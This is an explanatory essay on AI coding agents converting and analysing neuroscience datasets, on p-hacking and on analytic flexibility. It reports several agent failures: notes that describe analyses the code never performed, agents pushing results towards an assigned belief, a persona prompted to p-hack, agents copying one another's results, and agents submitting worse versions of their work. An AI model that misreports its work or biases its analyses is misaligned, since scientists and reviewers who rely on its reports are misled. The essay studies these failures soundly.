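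The agent can run the test with the shuffling method described earlier, swapping "before" and "after" at random within each trial. If the area contains 500 recorded neurons and none responds, about 25 will still pass at the 0.05 level, so the agent has to correct for the number of tests. Neurons from the same mouse are also all affected by its movements and alertness, so they provide weaker evidence than the same number of neurons from different mice.

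The user might then ask whether the neurons fire more before the mouse chooses left. The consortium's files record a left choice as +1 and a right choice as −1, the reverse of what most people would guess. The older Claude Code got this backwards in all three of its runs, and in one it wrote the wrong meaning into a code comment. Codex found the correct convention in the consortium's own software in each of its three runs.

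Finally, the agent reports that some percentage of neurons in the secondary motor cortex respond to visual stimuli, probably with a figure. A careful user might check the agent's notes, but these can be right even when the analysis is wrong. In the Allen data, an "experiment" is one layer of tissue, and a "session" can include up to eight layers filmed at once. In all six runs, the agent explained this distinction correctly in its notes, then wrote code that treated each layer as a separate session.

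### Eight datasets and 1,236 decisions

Zhang and Branson asked each agent to convert a study's data into a common format, which scientists often have to do before they can combine datasets. The format had to let one program, a simple decoder, predict what the mouse was doing or seeing from its neural activity. Claude Code used the model Opus 4.6, and Codex used GPT-5.4. Each agent tried every dataset three times, with up to 24 hours per run.

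In early tests, the agents guessed what variables meant from their names and skipped basic checks, such as whether the number of trials matched the paper. The researchers therefore wrote a long prompt that made the agents work through the code, the data and the paper in order, keep notes, compare the sources and try a small sample first. Someone who just types a question would probably get worse results.

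Zhang and Branson also converted all eight datasets themselves so they could compare the agents' work with their own. They checked the format of each agent's file, the numbers of sessions, mice, trials and neurons, and the accuracy of the decoder. All 48 runs produced data the decoder could use, but only 5 of the 24 Claude Code runs and 6 of the 24 Codex runs passed every check. They later repeated the test with a revised prompt and newer models, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6.

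| Dataset | Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | Codex, GPT-5.4 | Claude Code, Opus 5 | Codex, GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allen Institute, flashing images | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| International Brain Laboratory, left or right choice | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Hippocampus, maps of space | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Hippocampus, position relative to a reward | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
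| Developing brain, same cells over time | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Many regions, movement guided by memory | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Thought and movement in a licking task | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Visual cortex, virtual corridor | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| **All runs that passed every check** | **5 of 24** | **6 of 24** | **7 of 24** | **4 of 24** |

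These totals are a rough guide, because an agent could fail a check by making a reasonable choice that differed from the researchers' own, or do well on one because of a mistake. For example, the run that averaged the Allen data over 750 milliseconds got a better decoder score than the reference, and the reversed left and right labels were no harder to predict than the correct ones.

Zhang and a second rater each assessed 1,236 of the agents' decisions, about 26 per run. They rated each decision as incorrect, concerning, ok, a match with the reference, or better than the reference. Zhang rated 159 of them, or 13 per cent, as incorrect or concerning. The two raters agreed about 90 per cent of the time on whether a decision was acceptable, but the second flagged 95 of Zhang's 159 and added 59 others. Some of this disagreement is ordinary between experts who would each have analysed the data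 differently.

Few of the errors were programming failures. Zhang and Branson sort most of them into five kinds:

- The agent kept the wrong trials, neurons or sessions.
- It used the wrong time resolution, or lined up two streams of data badly.
- It botched a calculation with several steps. One study's camera had dropped a few frames, and two runs simply stretched the video measurements to fill the gap, which put them out of step with the neural data.
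- It assumed something about the data without checking, as with the left and right choices.
- It trusted a misleading variable name. In one study, fields called "R" and "L" sound like the side on which the mouse licked. They record the side on which it was supposed to lick, and four of the six runs got this wrong.

The last mistake is nasty because the labels are wrong only on trials where the mouse made an error, and those may be the trials a researcher cares about most.

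The same agent also gave different results from one run to the next. For more than a fifth of the decisions, the best and worst of its three attempts were at least one grade apart, and for about one in twenty, the best was graded a match and the worst incorrect. A user could run an agent several times and check every disagreement. That would have caught the dropped frames, but not the reversed choices or the split-up Allen sessions, where every run by the same agent gave the same wrong answer.

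The agents did not clearly do better on NWB files or on the two consortia's carefully prepared data, an awkward result for people who have spent years on data standards. They often ignored the official software and read the raw files directly, and making them use the software had no significant effect. Eight datasets are too few to settle whether standards help, and standards may have had benefits the test couldn't measure, such as getting laboratories to publish usable data at all. But the agents mostly failed to understand what the data meant, and a standard file layout conveys only part of that meaning.

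Newer models and better prompts both helped. The best combination, Opus 5 with the revised prompt, made acceptable decisions 91 per cent of the time on average, this time as judged by AI models that could consult the researchers' reference solutions. That is a good rate by most standards, but a dataset requires many decisions. If each of 26 decisions had an independent 91 per cent chance of being right, only about 9 per cent of runs would get them all right. Mistakes tend to cluster, so the true share is probably higher, though still well below what mass production would require.

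Progress was also uneven. Codex handled the International Brain Laboratory's data perfectly with GPT-5.4, but passed only once in three attempts with GPT-5.6. Anyone who used the first round to decide which agent to trust with which data would have been misled in the second. Companies have since released stronger models, which may well do better, but researchers will probably still need to check an agent's work on each dataset.

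### Whether AI can do the checking

Another agent could look for these mistakes, a job that Harris thinks AI may eventually do better than human reviewers. Zhang and Branson tested this by asking Claude and Codex to rate the same 1,236 decisions. The agents had the paper, the code and the task description but no reference solution, which is the normal situation when someone converts a new dataset.

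Claude caught 28 per cent of the mistakes that Zhang had found, and Codex caught 56 per cent. Roughly two-thirds or more of the decisions they flagged were false alarms, which Zhang had accepted. The second human rater caught 60 per cent, only slightly more than Codex, but flagged fewer than half as many decisions. Using one company's model to judge the other's work didn't help.

When the judges also had the researchers' reference solution, Claude caught 72 per cent of the mistakes and Codex 86 per cent. Both still often marked down an agent for harmless differences from the reference, but their judging was good enough for Zhang and Branson to score the newer models automatically. This method doesn't help much with a dataset nobody has converted before, because a person has to write the reference solution first and then has little need of the agent's conversion.

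### A fly experiment from video to result

In *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline*, Horstmann, Lin and colleagues (2026) went beyond converting data and tested how far agents could get with a whole analysis. Branson also worked on this study, so it is not fully independent of the benchmark. The study concerns optogenetics, in which researchers genetically modify animals so that light can switch chosen neurons on or off. The question was whether doing this to fruit flies changes how they walk.

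Getting from video to an answer takes seven stages. The agent has to track each fly, put the tracks into a common set of coordinates, find 21 points on each body, calculate measures of movement, and identify when a fly is walking. It then divides each leg's movement into "swing", when the leg is in the air, and "stance", when it is on the ground. Finally, it tests whether the stances of ten genetic lines differ in length from those of a control group. The team tried Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, each in two agent programs, and compared the models' work with methods that scientists in the field already trust.

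The agents did well at several stages when they worked on them one at a time. Nearly every run successfully calculated the movement measures and identified walking. Most setups could also align the tracks and find the body points, and the agents based on Opus could do the final statistics. But no run tracked the flies acceptably, and only one setup ever passed the stage that separates swing from stance.

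The difference seems to come largely from whether the agent had a score to aim at. For the body points it had labelled examples, so it could try a method, measure the error and try again. In every run with more than one attempt, the agent finished with a better version than it started with, and in nine of 11 it submitted its best. For tracking whole flies it had no labels, so it had to judge the quality of its tracks itself. In six of eight runs it submitted a worse version than an earlier one, and in four of the eight its final version was worse than its first.

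A scientist in that position would check the tracks by drawing them over the video. The agents did this too, but often missed errors or explained them away. In one submitted solution, every marker that should have been on a fly was beside it, and markers often appeared where there was no fly. As with formal proofs in mathematics, the agents made steady progress where they could get feedback on their work.

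The agents found it much harder to do all seven stages in one run, even with full instructions for each. They used simpler methods than they had on the separate stages and made formatting errors they had previously avoided. None of the 12 complete runs passed the final test, and together they found one of the 48 significant effects they should have found. When Horstmann and colleagues supplied correct results for all the earlier stages, three of six runs passed. A user relying on the complete runs would have wrongly concluded that the neurons made no difference, whereas most worries about automated science are about false discoveries.

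The human standard was also imperfect. While preparing the tasks, the team found bugs in the scientists' own code that peer review had missed.

### Minutes for an answer

Harris's "matter of minutes" is believable as a claim about speed. In *Demos from my Connectomics MCP*, a researcher who spent three years of a PhD analysing wiring diagrams of the brain describes connecting Claude Code to three of them. Claude Code mapped the fly's circuits for spatial memory and sense of direction in six minutes, where even a simple question used to take hours of reading documentation and writing code. However, wiring diagrams are a different kind of data from recordings, and the researcher's three years of experience must make it easier to spot a wrong answer.

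Agents can already take a request and produce a full report from brain recordings. *BrainPilot* (2026) describes an agent that investigated whether neurons in the retrosplenial cortex, an area involved in navigation, track an animal's location. The agent ordered the neurons using the odd-numbered trials, then sensibly checked that the pattern held in the even-numbered ones. *NS-Copilot* (2026) demonstrates its agent on a working-memory dataset from DANDI. But in both cases the developers were demonstrating their own product, and neither demonstration amounts to a test like Zhang and Branson's.

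The IBL AI Agent may do better than a general coding agent. Its makers know their data, and a couple of sentences about the quality filter and the meaning of +1 might have prevented two of the worst errors in the benchmark. Answering Harris's question is also a smaller task than converting a whole study, so the agent has fewer chances to make mistakes. Nobody appears to have published a test of the tool. Until someone does, it is fair to assume that it can give a scientist who knows these recordings a useful draft answer in minutes. But Harris wants new conclusions for "anyone asking", and most people asking would not notice if the agent counted 600,000 neurons instead of 72,000.

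The evidence gives less support to Harris's hope of combining tens or hundreds of datasets with little effort. Converting 100 datasets, at 26 decisions each, would take about 2,600 decisions. If 91 per cent of them are acceptable, more than 200 are not, and an AI judge without a reference would miss many of those. Scattered errors would often only add noise and make a real effect look weaker. Systematic errors are more dangerous. For example, treating every layer of an Allen recording as a separate session could give some mice up to eight times their proper weight. Someone would have to check for such errors, which takes the kind of effort Harris hopes to avoid, though probably less than before, because reviewing a draft conversion is easier than writing one. A team willing to do that could plausibly combine tens of datasets now.

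Laboratories could make the checking easier. Zhang and Branson advise them above all to publish working code that loads and analyses their data, so that an agent can see how the laboratory uses each variable. They also want clear variable names, or at least notes explaining the confusing ones, and ready-made versions of the quantities most people will need. They suggest publishing the numbers that a correct analysis should produce as well. For example, a laboratory could easily write a short script that stops when the neuron count is eight times too high.

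Magland's notebooks could supply some of that code if the people who collected the data corrected them first. The notes that Harris wants agents to keep would need the same correction, because the agents' notes on the Allen data described an analysis their code did not carry out. Everyone who reuses a dataset now has to discover its pitfalls separately, though its owners already know most of them and could write them down once.

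## How many analyses of one dataset produce false findings

An agent that understands a dataset perfectly can still report false findings, because some analyses come out significant by chance. In The Transmitter, Harris worries that having thousands of independent agents analyze one fully open dataset is "a recipe for industrial-scale p-hacking".

Suppose agents test 1,000 hypotheses on such a dataset, and 100 of the hypotheses are true. The tests have 80 per cent power, so they will detect 80 of the 100 real effects. At the customary threshold of 0.05, they will also find an "effect" for about 5 per cent of the 900 false hypotheses, or 45. Of the 125 significant results, 36 per cent are therefore false, even though each agent ran one honest test.

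Cheap analysis can easily increase the number of false findings. An analyst who tries five unrelated analyses of a false hypothesis has a 23 per cent chance of getting at least one significant result, and a p-hacker reports only that one. Researchers mostly test ideas they have some reason to believe when a test takes months of work, but they may test less plausible ones when it costs a dollar or two.

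Harris's remedy is to retest each finding on data that nobody has explored. The right-hand columns below show what would survive if the second dataset were independent of the first and as good.

| Situation | After one dataset | Share false | After a second dataset | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of 1,000 hypotheses true, one analysis each | 80 true, 45 false | 36% | 64 true, 2 false | 3% |
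| 100 of 1,000 true, best of five analyses | 100 true, 204 false | 67% | 80 true, 10 false | 11% |
| 10 of 1,000 true, one analysis each | 8 true, 50 false | 86% | 6.4 true, 2.5 false | 28% |

Real analyses of the same data overlap, so five tries would produce fewer than 204 false findings. But the table also assumes that each test gives a false positive only 5 per cent of the time, which is often too optimistic for brain recordings.

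### Experts who disagree about the same data

P-hacking is possible because most datasets allow many defensible analyses, a property called analytic flexibility. Researchers measure it with many-analyst studies, in which independent teams test the same question on the same data.

The best-known example in neuroscience is *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, by Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues (2020). They gave 70 teams brain scans of 108 people who had made decisions involving risk. The scans used functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks brain activity indirectly through changes in the blood. Each team had up to 100 days to say whether the data supported nine hypotheses, such as whether activity in a particular region rose with the size of a possible gain.

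No two teams used the same workflow. The teams mostly agreed on four hypotheses. For one of these, 84 per cent found a significant result, and for each of the other three, only about 6 per cent did. For the remaining five hypotheses, between 21 and 37 per cent of teams found an effect. On average, 20 per cent of teams disagreed with the majority, out of a possible maximum of 50 per cent. For every hypothesis, including the three that almost every team rejected, at least four workflows gave a significant result. Someone who wanted a positive answer could therefore have got one by copying a method that a real laboratory used.

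Some of the disagreement came from error. On two of the hypotheses, seven teams produced brain maps that were the opposite of the main group's, and four of the seven had used statistical models that failed to separate the effect of gains from the brain's general response to the task. Much of the disagreement also arose when teams turned similar maps into yes-or-no answers, since the maps agreed better than the answers did. When Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues pooled the maps, they found significant activity for eight of the nine hypotheses.

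Scientists who record individual neurons have tended to think they were safer, because a neuron either fires or doesn't. The organisers of the Brainhack hackathon tested this in March 2026, as they describe in The Transmitter's *Eighteen teams analyzed the same neurophysiology dataset—and got wildly different answers*. They gave 18 teams the same recordings from three unnamed brain areas in 18 mice. One task was to say which area, if any, had the most sharp-wave ripples, short bursts of fast rhythmic activity best known from the hippocampus.

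Twelve of the 17 teams that answered found no difference between the areas, but their ripple counts disagreed. Some had detected almost no ripples, while others had found up to 10 a minute in every area, because they defined ripples differently. Some counted any strong enough signal in the right frequency band, some also required a slower "sharp wave" at the same moment, and some relied partly on judging ripples by eye. On two other questions, about how brain areas or pairs of neurons influence or accompany each other, the teams split almost evenly among the available answers. A similar event in 2025 had produced similar disagreement.

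The organisers had left the questions vague on purpose, and a team with months to spend would probably have asked what they meant. But the teams had no hypothesis to defend and nothing to publish. They also agreed much better on a question about decoding, which means predicting something from neural activity, probably because the accuracy of a prediction is a single well-defined number. So disagreement about brain recordings seems to depend heavily on how precisely the question is stated.

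### Correlations with nothing behind them

Years before his essay, Harris studied another source of false findings, nonsense correlations. Neurons' firing rates drift during a recording, for example because the probe moves slightly in the brain, and behaviour also drifts as the animal tires.

In *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, Harris (2020) simulated 10 neurons whose firing rates drifted over 200 trials, and generated the animal's behaviour independently of them. A standard statistical test of whether the neurons predicted the behaviour gave a significant result in all 1,000 simulations. The test assumes that the trials are independent, but when both firing rates and behaviour drift, 200 trials contain far less evidence than 200 independent trials would.

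Meijer (2021), in *Neurons in the mouse brain correlate with cryptocurrency price*, made the same point with real data from the Allen Institute. Around 70 per cent of some 40,000 mouse neurons had firing rates that correlated significantly with the price of Bitcoin or Ethereum at the time of the recording. About 35 per cent of the neurons still passed after Meijer applied the Bonferroni correction, a strict method that divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. The correction protects against the false positives that come from running many valid tests, but these tests weren't valid.

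The problem has a good solution when experimenters have randomised the variable they are studying. In the International Brain Laboratory's task, the pattern is more likely to appear on the left for a stretch of trials, then on the right. The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them* uses this task to show how a false correlation can arise. If the probe drifts away from a neuron after the first 100 trials, and those trials happened to be a "left" stretch, the neuron will seem to fire more when the pattern is likelier on the left. To guard against this, an analyst generates many fake sessions with the same random rule and checks whether the neurons' activity matches the real sequence better than the fake ones. The consortium's paper, *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour*, uses such "pseudo-sessions" in analysing the side on which the pattern appears.

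An agent could also use the method, but only if it knows the method is needed. If it shuffles individual trials instead, as a beginner might, it will break up the long stretches and make the real sequence look special. If a thousand agents all make this choice, their results will agree, and an observer could easily mistake that agreement for confirmation.

### What happened to a national health survey

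Open health data has already been easy to analyze for several years. The US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) records hundreds of facts about thousands of Americans in each round, and free software can load them straight into a statistics program. Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025), in *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, searched for papers that used NHANES to link a single factor to a single health condition. They found 341 over about ten years. The number averaged four a year from 2014 to 2021, then rose to 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in 2024 up to 9 October.

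Depression was the most common condition, with 28 papers linking it to factors such as blood pressure, dietary vitamin C and poor dental health. Each paper reported a significant result without correcting for the tests in the others. When Suchak and colleagues corrected for all 28 tests together, only 13 results remained significant. Even 13 may be too many, because they could count only published tests. If researchers had tried 300 factors and published only the 28 that gave significant results, the proper correction would have been much stricter.

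The papers also show signs that researchers chose data to suit a result. Of 14 papers on one blood marker of inflammation, only four used all the available years. Two of the 14 linked the marker to diabetes, one using data from 2003 to 2018 and the other from 2017 to 2020, although the survey had usable data from 1999 to 2020. There can be good reasons to leave out some years, but a researcher who can pick any range of years without explanation has many chances to find a low p-value.

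Researchers also kept publishing the same results. In *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era*, Maupin, Suchak and colleagues (2025) found 411 papers that together covered just 156 pairs of factor and outcome. The number of such papers rose from 12 in 2022 to 198 in 2024, while the total number of papers using NHANES roughly doubled.

In *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*, Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026) examined 36 health datasets and identified nine that seemed to attract paper mills, businesses that sell low-quality or fabricated manuscripts to people who need publications. The number of papers published using those nine datasets rose from 7,655 in 2022 to 23,005 in 2025. The 2025 figure is 11,577 higher than a forecast that, according to the GRADE Working Group's *Do you Know Where Your Data are Coming From?* (2026),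 extended the trends from before 2023. Titles also grew more alike. For one of the datasets, the share of titles containing the word "trends" rose from 20 to 69 per cent in three years.

It is hard to say how much AI contributed to this. The number of NHANES papers was already rising steeply in 2022, and ChatGPT came out only at the end of November that year, so language models can't have started the rise. Nor does a higher count than forecast show that the extra papers are false. But the episode does show that open data, easy software and a reward for publishing were enough to produce something like the p-hacking Harris fears, before agents could do the whole job.

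### Agents with opinions

*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) tested what happens when agents do the whole job, using four questions on which human researchers disagree: whether immigration weakens support for the welfare state, whether coffee affects health, whether social media harms teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance of two groups of gut bacteria affects body weight.

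Every agent was Claude Code running the model Sonnet 4.6. Agents given the same question got the same data and the same instruction to analyse it rigorously. The only difference was a short paragraph giving the agent a prior belief, for or against. Nobody told the agents to p-hack or to reach a particular answer. Each agent worked for ten rounds, fitting ten statistical models in each, and then picked one of its 100 models to report. Miao and colleagues ran 20 agents for each side of each question, 160 in all.

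The agents tended to find what they "believed". On immigration, the researchers could compare them with 42 human teams that had analysed the same survey and stated their own views. The average estimates of pro- and anti-immigration humans differed by 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points of welfare support for each percentage point of immigrants in the population. For the agents the gap was 0.020, about 72 per cent as large. But the agents were far more divided in statistical significance. The gap between the two sides' Z-scores, which measure how many standard errors a result lies from zero, was about nine times as large for the agents as for the humans.

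Miao and colleagues also scrambled the data so that immigration had no connection with attitudes to welfare. Agents with opposite beliefs still reached opposite conclusions, though the gap shrank to 0.008. Some of the disagreement on the real data must therefore have come from the agents interpreting actual patterns differently, and some from the agents finding patterns in noise.

Because the agents logged everything, one can see how the bias developed. In the first round the two sides got nearly identical results. Then two agents saw almost the same small negative relationship between immigration and support for welfare. The anti-immigration agent took it as a finding, while the pro-immigration agent suspected that differences between countries were distorting the result and tried other models. That suspicion was sensible, which is why this kind of bias is hard to catch. The gap between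 the two sides widened over the ten rounds, and again when each agent chose its final model.

After a round of criticism and revision, 137 of the 160 reports, or 86 per cent, passed a review by a different AI model that looked for major errors in method. People with doctoral-level training in statistics reviewed 40 of the reports without knowing that an AI had done the analyses, and a majority of the three reviewers passed 31. The reviewers didn't agree with one another especially well, so the pass rates are rough. They also worked from summaries about as detailed as a typical publication, and such summaries don't mention the 99 models the agent left out.

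Each run took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68. At that price, someone who wants a respectable analysis that supports a particular conclusion can keep running new ones until they get it.

An earlier experiment found that beliefs alone matter less. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) used four language models to run AI analysts 4,946 times on three datasets. One dataset came from a study in which 29 human teams asked whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found significant evidence that they do, and nine did not. The other two datasets came from a randomised trial of AI assistance for programmers and a long-running survey of American voters.

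Bertran and colleagues gave the analysts five personas. One found the hypothesis implausible, one was neutral and one found it plausible. A fourth looked for supporting evidence within normal practice, and a fifth was explicitly encouraged to search as a p-hacker would. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between the most sceptical persona and the p-hacking one, depending on the dataset. The difference between analysts who merely found the hypothesis implausible and those who found it plausible was modest.

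The two experiments' results may differ because Miao and colleagues made every agent fit 100 models, which gave even a mild preference many chances to affect the results. Bertran and colleagues let their analysts decide how much to explore. If so, an agent with a slight leaning becomes more likely to produce a false finding the longer it works, and agents are good at long, patient work. Nobody seems to have tested this directly.

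In a stricter form of review, Bertran and colleagues had an AI auditor read the full record of each run, including the code and intermediate results. It passed 3,303 runs, or 67 per cent. It rejected 57 per cent of the would-be p-hackers' runs but only 23 per cent of the neutral analysts' runs, so it evidently noticed some of the cheating. Even so, the analyses that passed still tended to favour the conclusion their persona favoured. The largest gap, 66 points, came from the randomised trial. Randomisation removes many sources of bias, but the analyst still chooses how to measure the outcome and what to adjust for.

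Agents disagree even when they have no assigned opinions. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 Claude Code agents ten years of data on trading in a large American stock fund and six hypotheses about the market. When asked whether trading volume had changed, agents that measured it in dollars found a rise of 6.1 per cent a year, and agents that counted shares found a fall of 4.6 per cent. Both can be right, because dollar volume also depends on the share price. The choice of measure accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the agents' answers.

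The agents then reviewed one another's work. After reading the reviews, 42 per cent changed the measure they used for a hypothesis, yet the spread of answers stayed almost the same. After they saw the five top-rated reports, the spread within the measures they converged on fell by 80 to 99 per cent. Gao and Xiao attribute most of this to imitation. On trading volume, 87 per cent of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, while 68 per cent of those that had used shares switched to dollars.

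Harris writes of "independent AI agents", but a thousand copies of one model may produce rather few independent analyses. In early trials, Gao and Xiao had to isolate the agents because some of them found and copied the others' results. Agents built on the same model also tend to choose the same methods. To measure market efficiency, all 50 agents that used the model Opus chose one kind of measure, while 87 per cent of those that used Sonnet chose another.

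### What private data can and cannot fix

Harris proposes splitting a dataset into public and private parts, as machine-learning competitions do. Researchers and their agents could p-hack the public data as much as they liked, because a pattern that existed only there would usually fail on the private data. In the first row of the table, the split cuts the share of false findings from 36 to 3 per cent.

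The recordings Harris wants agents to reuse are already public, so their owners would have to collect new data and hold some of it back for a second test. Splitting an existing dataset in two is easier but weakens both tests. If the full dataset gives 80 per cent power, half of it gives only about 51 per cent. Of 100 true effects, about 51 would pass the first test and 26 would pass both, so most of the real discoveries would be lost along with the false ones.

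The private data also becomes a less reliable test the more it is used. Suppose a website holds a private set of 1,000 trials in which a mouse chose left or right, and reveals whether a set of predictions is right more than half the time. An agent submits 100 sets of random guesses. It keeps those that beat 50 per cent and reverses the rest, so that every set is now slightly better than chance on these trials. Then it combines all 100 by majority vote. The combined prediction will be right on about 60 per cent of the private trials, which a single set of random guesses would almost never achieve, but it would be right on only half of new trials.

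This can happen without anyone cheating. Bertran and colleagues point to theoretical work from 2015 showing that repeated contact with a dataset can lead analysts to overfit, or mistake its quirks for real patterns, even when each step looks sound. A scientist who submits a hypothesis, hears that it failed, adjusts it and tries again is doing what the agent did, only more slowly. The organisers can limit submissions, make the threshold stricter as submissions accumulate, or replace the private data regularly. Competitions with a few hundred entrants can manage that, but it would be harder with thousands of agents, each able to produce a new hypothesis every few minutes.

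Private data does not protect against a bias that it shares with the public data. In simulations, Harris trained a model on some trials of a session and tested it on others, a standard method called cross-validation. When he chose the test trials at random, unrelated neurons appeared to predict the behaviour in 100 per cent of simulations. When he held back whole blocks of consecutive trials, this still happened in 54 or 92 per cent, depending on the kind of behaviour. The drift affected both the training and the test trials. Holding back entire sessions from other animals would have been much safer, so how the organisers divide the data matters a great deal.

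Even new subjects don't remove every shared bias. Three NHANES papers report that people with low vitamin D are more likely to be depressed. Maupin and colleagues cite a more careful analysis in which the link vanished after the researchers accounted for diet and access to food. A private half of NHANES would very probably have confirmed the misleading result, because people who eat poorly are in both halves. Both halves of a dataset would also contain any systematic error in converting the data, such as reversed labels for left and right.

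Finally, a conclusion can claim more than the test behind it showed, and Harris notes that most readers see the conclusion in words rather than the exact null hypothesis. In the immigration study, analyses based on the number of immigrants living in a country mostly pointed towards less support for welfare, while those based on the number of recent arrivals mostly pointed towards more. Private data might well confirm that one measure goes with slightly lower support for, say, public healthcare, but a headline that immigration undermines the welfare state would go far beyond that result.

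### Recording the plan and showing the alternatives

Preregistration counters p-hacking because researchers who have recorded their analysis plan in advance cannot quietly switch to whichever analysis gave a significant result. Harris acknowledges that preregistration is still rare in neuroscience.

Preregistration has a weakness when the data are open, because anyone can download them, run the analysis, see that it works and only then "preregister" it. AI agents could also register 1,000 different plans in an afternoon and publish the one that succeeded, so a register would have to show every plan and what happened to it. Preregistration also doesn't make experts agree, since two teams can each commit honestly to a different plan. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues had fixed the nine hypotheses in advance, and they think preregistered analysis plans would narrow researchers' freedom without preventing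 the variation they found.

A different approach is to run all the reasonable analyses and show the range of results. This used to take too much work for most questions, but agents make it easy. Miao and colleagues collected 4,392 analyses of the immigration question that had passed AI review, from agents that were for, against or neutral. About 71 per cent gave a negative estimate. The middle 95 per cent of the results ran from a strongly significant negative effect to a significant positive one, a range about 2.8 times as wide as the average margin of error of a single analysis. A reader who saw only one paper on the question would have been far too confident in its result.

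They use this collection to calculate what they call an m-value, with "m" for "multiverse". A p-value keeps the analysis fixed and asks how often chance would produce data this extreme. An m-value keeps the data fixed and asks how often a different reasonable analysis would produce a result this extreme:

m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with a result at or below the reported one) and (share with a result at or above it)

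For example, if 66 of the 4,392 analyses gave a result at least as negative as the one in a paper, the m-value would be 2 × 66/4,392, or 0.03. A low m-value means the paper's result is unusual among the possible ones, so the authors may have picked it. One of the human analyses had both a tiny p-value and a tiny m-value.

When Miao and colleagues applied this measure to the human teams' results, 13.5 per cent had an m-value below 0.05, where 5 per cent would be normal. Among the teams' statistically significant results the share was 40 per cent, compared with 16.7 per cent among the agents'. They see this as a sign of substantial selective reporting. They may be right, but about a fifth of the human analyses used methods that none of the agents used, and an unfamiliar method can give an unusual answer without any selective reporting. Gao and Xiao found a clear case of agents missing a method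 that people often use. All 150 of their agents fitted a straight-line trend, while 58 per cent of the human teams in an earlier study of the same kind had used a different approach based on relative changes, though the wording of the instructions may have pushed the agents towards a trend.

An m-value measures whether a result is typical, but the typical analysis can be wrong. Suppose 98 of 100 agents test drifting neurons in the naive way and all find a strong effect, while the other two use pseudo-sessions and find none. The two correct results would then get low m-values, of 0.04 or less, and be marked as atypical. It would help to have experts review every analysis before m-values are calculated, provided that the reviewers know about drift.

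The m-value is still useful as a cheap warning. The whole collection of analyses cost about $100, and researchers can reuse it for every paper on the same question. When Miao and colleagues rebuilt the collection with OpenAI's Codex, the two versions agreed on whether the m-value was below 0.05 for 93 per cent of the human results.

Gao and Xiao tried a related method on ten published papers from a leading management journal. One AI agent listed the possible choices, another ruled out the invalid ones before anyone had seen a result, and others ran and checked the rest. This cost between $28 and $96 per paper. They reproduced every paper's main estimate, and most of the alternative analyses agreed on its direction. But the share that kept both the direction and the statistical significance was never above 78 per cent, and for two papers it was zero. The ten papers were not a random sample,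 and agents judged which alternatives were valid, so these figures are weak evidence about research in general. Journals could probably afford such a check at these prices.

*Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes Brain Researcher, a system for agents that analyse brain scans, which combines several of these ideas. Before an analysis, the researcher can fill in a "commitment card" that fixes the question, the permitted alternatives and what would count as success or failure. The system seals the card with a digital fingerprint so that any later change can be detected. After the analysis, it runs the alternatives and labels each claim accepted, qualified, revised, blocked, rejected or deferred.

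In one trial, scientists asked whether people with schizophrenia differ from others more in the connections between the brain's networks than in those within them. The data came from 363 people. Brain Researcher ran 480 versions of the wider analysis, which gave 24 distinct comparisons for this hypothesis, and 12 of them supported it. Every comparison that used either of two common measures of correlation supported the hypothesis, and none that used the other two measures did. The system labelled the claim "qualified". This result is far more informative than a single p-value, because the scientists can see from it what to investigate next.

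In the same trial, a general-purpose coding agent took over part of the work after a server fault and counted every significant result as support for the hypothesis, including those that pointed the opposite way. Support rose sharply, to nearly 100 per cent. The automated review did not detect the mistake, and a person found it by reading the code and looking at the results. Chen and colleagues then added a check for it, which they could do only because someone had already found it.

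In another trial, Brain Researcher searched through 116 ways of predicting people's cognitive scores from their brain scans, the best of which reached a correlation of 0.487 with the real scores. The researcher then froze a related method, which reached 0.332 in repeated tests, against 0.235 for a reconstruction of a published method. The 0.487 and 0.332 figures aren't strictly comparable, but one should expect some drop after picking the best of so many attempts. All of these tests used the same group of volunteers, and Chen and colleagues accept that checks within one dataset cannot replace replication in another.

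## Peer review and the choice of what to read

A scientist with an honest result still needs other people to believe it and read it. Belief depends on what Harris calls validation, and readership depends on filtration. A careful count of neurons in a well-studied brain area may be sound but interest few people, while a paper that claims to locate consciousness would attract many readers even though it would probably be wrong.

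Peer review combines checking whether a paper is valid with choosing what is worth reading. Editors first reject many manuscripts without sending them to reviewers. Reviewers then look for mistakes and judge whether the work is important enough for that journal. After publication, citation counts serve as another filter, because readers tend to start with papers that others have cited. Citations take years to build up and are weak evidence of validity, since people also cite papers to disagree with them.

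Harris thinks filtration may fail first. In The Transmitter, he points to the growing number of papers and to reviewers' increasing use of AI, even where journals forbid it. Another reason to expect this is that people can limit validation to the papers they intend to rely on, but somebody has to sort every new paper.

### How fast the pile is growing

Monthly submissions to arXiv, a preprint archive mainly for physics, mathematics and computer science, rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026. The 2026 figure was a record, and those submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators, according to the archive's announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026).

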